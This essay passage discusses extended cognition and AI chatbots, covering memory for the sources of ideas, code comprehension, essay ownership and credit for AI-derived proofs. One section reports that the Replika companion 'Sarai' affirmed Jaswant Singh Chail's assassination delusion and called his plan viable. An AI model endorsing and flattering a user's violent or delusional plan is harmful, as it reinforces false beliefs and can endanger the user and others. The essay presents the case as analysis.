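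A company also decides how the chatbot behaves and how long it lasts. OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026). If the model had been part of those people's minds, a business decision would have changed all of them at once. This is possible, since Rita Leggett lost her implant when a company ran out of money. But such control by a company counts against Gutoreva and colleagues' proposal that safety must come from managing the person and the AI together, not from constraining an external system. A user can set boundaries for a chatbot but can't stop its maker from altering or withdrawing it.

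### Shared delusions

If thinking can be shared between a person and a chatbot, mistakes presumably can be too. Osler calls the result a distributed delusion. A chatbot may introduce an error into someone's remembering or planning, or it may confirm and elaborate a false belief the person already holds.

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail. In December 2021 Chail spent weeks telling "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*. Sarai affirmed this belief, called him "well trained" and assured him the plan was viable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

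Osler argues that a chatbot helps a person think, as a notebook does, but also seems to be someone else who agrees. When a married couple remember a holiday together, each can correct the other, so their agreement is some evidence that the memory is accurate. The chatbot Sarai gave Chail the feeling of agreement without an independent check. Otto could have written a delusion in his notebook, but he would have received no praise for it there.

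This explains a danger that the 1998 article did not consider, but it does not show that Chail's delusion was partly in the software. He had a clinical diagnosis, and only he believed he was an assassin. An embedded theorist can say that the chatbot's replies strengthened a delusion in his mind, as a flatterer's might have done. A single case also cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. Osler avoids some of these objections by treating distributed cognition as a matter of degree and taking no position on where extended minds begin.

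Osler also applies "delusion" and "hallucination" loosely to people without any illness, so a complaint that Bye and Kuhlmann make about public discussion generally could apply here too. They accept that chatbots can harm vulnerable people, but object to treating everyone who has long or close conversations with one as confused. Many such users know what they are talking to, and if an institution treats their accounts as symptoms, they have no way to answer. The objection is fair against a blanket presumption, but much weaker when a chatbot's replies have endorsed a plan to kill someone.

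### Remembering who had the idea

People who work with AI often cannot say afterwards which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from. The estimated accuracy was as follows:

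| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

An accuracy of 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. People who had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea usually mistook the idea for their own, rather than just forgetting where it came from. They were also almost as confident, rating their certainty at 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves.

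The task was somewhat artificial. When using the chatbot, participants had to paste in its text and could only delete parts of it, and they couldn't look at the old chats during the memory test. Psychologists have found similar mistakes among people who brainstorm together, so the confusion isn't unique to AI. Nor does it entitle participants to credit for the chatbot's ideas, since forgetting where an idea came from doesn't make someone its author. But unless Smith kept a record, he might honestly misremember a week later which ideas were his.

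### Understanding what one has made

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested understanding more directly. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each program, and five in a program the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them.

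The participants found 88.5% of the errors in programs they had written alone, 80% in those they had made with the chatbot and 66.9% in unfamiliar ones. They took about two minutes to search their own code and two and a half to search the AI-assisted code. So they understood the programs they made with the chatbot fairly well, though less well than those they wrote themselves. About half rated their understanding of the two programs equally, and only 12 of 33 said they understood their own code better.

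For these small tasks, the drawbacks were slight compared with the benefit. Programming took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot. Using the chatbot added half a minute of searching and a few more missed errors. The balance could be much worse in a large system that someone has to maintain for years. One participant said of some code that had passed its tests, "That's a problem for my future self." The chatbot was also a fairly weak model. In the researchers' own trials it failed one of the tasks on all ten first attempts, so participants often had to work out what was wrong. A stronger model would give them less reason to look for errors.

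Other results cited by Oertel and colleagues are mixed. In a study of 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent, which does more of the work on its own, recalled much less about their code than those who used a chatbot. A study of 21 developers found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes a way to tell whether someone's thinking has moved into an AI system or has simply decayed. If it has moved, the person and the AI together should do at least as well as the person once did alone. If it has decayed, even the two together will do worse on new problems. Let H be the person's original performance and C their performance with the AI. Zhao's condition for a successful transfer is then

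C ≥ H

This is too easy to satisfy, because someone who forwards every question to an excellent chatbot and returns its answers unread will do very well. It would help to also require C > A, where A is how well the AI does by itself, so that the person still contributes something. Zhao also requires, among other things, that the person and the system adapt to each other, and suggests a minimum of six months for this. But a person can adapt by learning to leave everything to the system.

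### Feeling that a text is one's own

The best-known recent experiment on ownership is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. The ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Kosmyna and colleagues also reported that this group showed the weakest connections between brain areas. Eighteen participants returned for a final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written alone used it.

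Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) give good reasons for caution in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. Quoting a sentence from memory is a poor test of whether someone understood their own argument. The people who used a search engine quoted as well as those who worked alone, so relying on an outside tool did no harm by itself. Stanković and colleagues also point out that counting which connections are stronger in one group than another doesn't measure how hard anyone was thinking.

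Their comment on ownership matters most here. The ChatGPT users may have felt that the essays were less theirs because they had written less of them. If so, the feeling was accurate and is not a sign of damage. But feelings of ownership don't always match the facts. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that people may see AI-assisted text as less their own even when they asked for it and made the final decisions. The participants in the memory experiment made the opposite mistake when they claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own.

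### When the main ideas of a proof come from AI

Hawking sometimes gave a student an idea, left the student to work out the calculations and then judged the result. With AI, the roles can also be reversed. Suppose three computer scientists want a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns joined by cable. They give the problem to an AI model, which produces a new algorithm and the main ideas of a proof that the algorithm is correct. The three then check every step, simplify the argument and publish a paper under their own names.

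It is hard to give Hawking most of the credit for his students' papers and also give these three most of the credit for their own. If credit goes to whoever had the main idea, Hawking gets much of it but these three get little. They get much more if it goes to whoever makes sure that an idea works and puts it in a form others can follow, but by that standard so do Hawking's students.

The three researchers were doing something else while the model searched for a proof, so there was too little back-and-forth for the search to count as part of their thinking under Palermos's test, although a defender of extended cognition might say that it was. Once they have checked the proof, they know that the theorem is true and presumably why. They can know this without having discovered it, just as most mathematicians know many theorems they didn't discover.

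Conference organisers might worry that some authors don't understand the papers they submit. They could ask for a video with each paper of an author explaining the work.

Being able to explain a result is fairly good evidence that a person understands it, but almost no evidence of where the result came from. A schoolteacher can explain Pythagoras's theorem without having discovered it. The three researchers could make an excellent video about ideas that came from a model, and the rule would still be working as intended, because they could answer for the paper.

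Someone who can't explain a result may still know it. A physicist who must trust her colleagues about the detector's software can still know what the detector found. Stephen Hawking could explain his work, but he gave his lectures by playing prepared text through a speech synthesizer. On video, this would look much the same as someone playing a script that a chatbot wrote.

A prepared explanation is therefore easier to fake than an answer to an unexpected question. An examiner could ask the authors what would go wrong if they left out one step of the algorithm, or give them a version of the proof with a planted error, as Oertel and colleagues did with programs. Someone who had only memorised the script would probably miss the error.
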